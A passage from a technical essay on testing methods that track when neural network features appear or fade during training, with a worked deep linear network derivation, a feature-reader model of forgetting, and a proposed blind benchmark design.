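The team interprets this as a sign that MGPfact handles real noise well. That may be true, but the real and simulated sets also differ in shape, which alone can change a ranking. In the tree-shaped part of the original collection, 39 of the 80 real sets are linear (49%), compared with 30 of the 136 simulated ones (22%). Consistent with an effect of shape, scShaper had the highest branch score on the real sets even though it can't draw a branch, but its lead over MGPfact was not statistically significant.

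Neither ranking is clearly right. The simulated sets have exact answers but simplified cells, while the answers for the real sets are less reliable. Because 72% of the test sets were simulated, the overall average mostly measures performance on simulations. Reporting a score for each trajectory shape, separately for real and simulated data, is more useful than naming a single overall winner.

### A network that can be solved on paper

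For neural networks, the counterpart of a simulated cell can be a network whose whole training run follows from an equation. Saxe and colleagues analysed one such network, the deep linear network, in 2014. With two layers of weights, its output is W₂W₁x. The output is a linear function of the input because there is no ReLU, but the learning is nonlinear because the two weight matrices are multiplied together.

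Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. A singular value decomposition splits the relation between inputs and correct outputs into components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength s. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, the network learns each component independently of the others.

For one component, let b be the weight from the input pattern to a hidden unit and c the weight from that unit to the output pattern. The network's strength for this component is a = bc, and its loss is ½(s − bc)². Under gradient descent with very small steps, where τ sets the time scale,

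τ db/dt = c(s − bc)

τ dc/dt = b(s − bc)

By the product rule, a changes at the rate

τ da/dt = (b² + c²)(s − a)

If b and c start equal, they stay equal, so b² and c² are both a. This gives

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because a is small, and slow again at the end because s − a is small. To solve the equation, divide by a(s − a) and use the identity 1/(a(s − a)) = (1/s)(1/a + 1/(s − a)). Integrating gives

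ln(a/(s − a)) = 2st/τ + constant

and so, if a starts at a₀,

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

The component reaches half its final strength when the second term of the denominator equals 1, which happens at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a component with s = 3 reaches half strength at ln(2999)/6, or about 1.33, and one with s = 1 does so at ln(999)/2, or about 3.45.

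| Time | Component with s = 3 | Component with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2.5 | 2.997 | 0.129 |
| 5 | 3.000 | 0.957 |

With checkpoints only at times 0 and 5, a researcher sees that both components are absent at first and learned by the end, but can't tell which was learned first. A checkpoint at 2.5 settles the order, as would any other between 1.33 and 3.45. If checkpoints are 5 units apart and start at a random time, one falls in that window only 42% of the time.

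When both components start at the same size, the stronger one reaches half strength first. If the weaker component instead starts at 0.07, it reaches half strength at 1.29, slightly before the stronger one. Each component ends at the same strength in both runs, so a researcher can't tell from the final strengths alone which came first.

The loss can help here, because developers usually record it far more often than they save weights. Learning a component removes about ½s² from the loss, so the original example has a drop of 4.5 followed by a drop of 0.5. We can match each drop to a component because there are only two components and their strengths are known, but in a language model thousands of such drops overlap.

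### Networks whose features are known

The deep linear network has no surplus of features competing for space, whereas real networks seem to represent more features than they have units. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, study this with a "feature-reader model", which reworks the network that Saxe and colleagues analysed. Its output is

ŷ = wᵀΦf

The list f gives the strength of each feature in the input, so the features are known by construction. Each column φᵢ of Φ is the direction in which the network stores feature i, and w is a probe that reads out the answer. To measure how clearly the network stores a feature, the team uses its allocated capacity:

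Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is 1 if the feature is at right angles to all the others. Two features of length 1 at an angle of 60° each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the first then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5. If the two had been at right angles, its capacity would have stayed at 1.

A network can lose a feature because the feature fades, because it overlaps with another, or because the probe no longer reads the right direction. Retraining the probe can fix the last problem, but later layers can't recover lost capacity.

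The model also shows when each kind of loss is likely. When the network trains on a new task with learning rate η, the expected change in a feature's direction is

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼGᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

Here γⱼ is how strongly the probe reads feature j, Gᵢⱼ is the average product of features i and j over the new inputs, and βᵢ is the average product of feature i and the correct answer. If feature i never appears in the new task, Gᵢⱼ and βᵢ are zero and its direction doesn't change. If it appears but is useless for the task, βᵢ is zero but the first term usually isn't, so training moves its direction without any benefit.

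Masip and colleagues confirmed this by training the model on five tasks in sequence. It forgot most when the old features kept appearing in the new tasks without being useful, and using more probes increased the forgetting. Adding linear layers caused some forgetting even when the tasks shared no features, which the single-layer equation does not predict.

The model makes it easy to construct cases where methods that track features should fail. If training rotated all the φᵢ and w together, every output and every capacity would stay the same, but a method that matches features by direction would wrongly show many features disappearing. If two features always appear together at equal strength, the activations contain only the sum φ₁ + φ₂, so no dictionary can separate them. If later data contain the first feature alone, the dictionary will show it as new, even though the network had stored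 it all along.

The paper's main experiments measured the known features directly and didn't test a crosscoder on them. The team instead used crosscoders on a vision transformer that learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time. As new tasks arrived, the directions of important features overlapped only slightly more than before, but the features faded. To test whether accuracy had dropped because the classifier was misreading the features, the team built a new one from the features' current directions. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only marginally for the others, which points to fading as the cause.

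The team calls these results preliminary and warns that a crosscoder's features are not ground truth. They trained four networks and only one crosscoder for each, so they can't tell whether a difference comes from the networks or from the dictionaries. A crosscoder can also make a lasting feature appear to fade, as Pythia's readout features did when He and colleagues changed the set of checkpoints.

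### A blind test for tracking methods

A fair test needs two teams. The first builds small networks with known features and plants events in them, such as a feature that appears at a certain step, one that fades, one that rotates, and a pair whose order depends on their starting sizes. The second team receives only the activations at chosen checkpoints, without being told how many features or events there are, and must submit its answers before seeing the truth. It may answer "can't tell", which is correct when two events fall between the same two checkpoints and nothing else shows their order.

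Tests on neural networks should also include networks that do not develop. *Exploratory trajectory inference reveals convergent lineages for CD8 T cells* does something similar for cells, using ordinary blood cells as a negative control alongside simulated data from dyngen. Any development a method finds in such a control is an artifact of the method.

Three conditions should vary independently:

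| Condition | Example settings | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint spacing | ½, 1, 2 and 5 times the gap between two events | Lost or invented order |
| Noise in the activations | None, low, high | False births and deaths |
| Dictionary seed | Five per network | Features that exist only in one dictionary |

This gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 analyses per network, which is feasible for networks this small. Varying the conditions together matters because they interact. In the deep linear example, a checkpoint at 2.5 shows the order of the two components. But if measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, the weaker component appears to be past half strength 18% of the time, and in those cases the order is hidden again.

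The score should compare each method with a simple baseline, such as matching features by the correlation of their responses. The test also needs enough independent cases. With one pair of events in each of 20 networks, guessing gets at least 15 orders right only 2% of the time. Repeating the analysis with five dictionary seeds still gives only 20 independent cases, because the five dictionaries describe the same events.

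Agreement between seeds measures stability, and biologists have a similar test for it. *Quantifying stability via count splitting to guide model selection* splits each cell's counts in two and checks whether a velocity method gives both halves the same arrow. A method that makes the same error on both halves will pass, so the blind test should report stability and accuracy separately.

The builders should test the methods on at least two kinds of network, including some that break the methods' assumptions. Training some with Adam would break the assumption of gradient flow, and letting features appear together would make them harder for a dictionary to separate. The builders can also plant an event in a real language model by adding an invented name to the training text only after step 5,000. A method that finds a feature specific to that name at step 3,000 has made an error, because the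 model can't have learned the name by then. Most of the model's other features would remain unknown.
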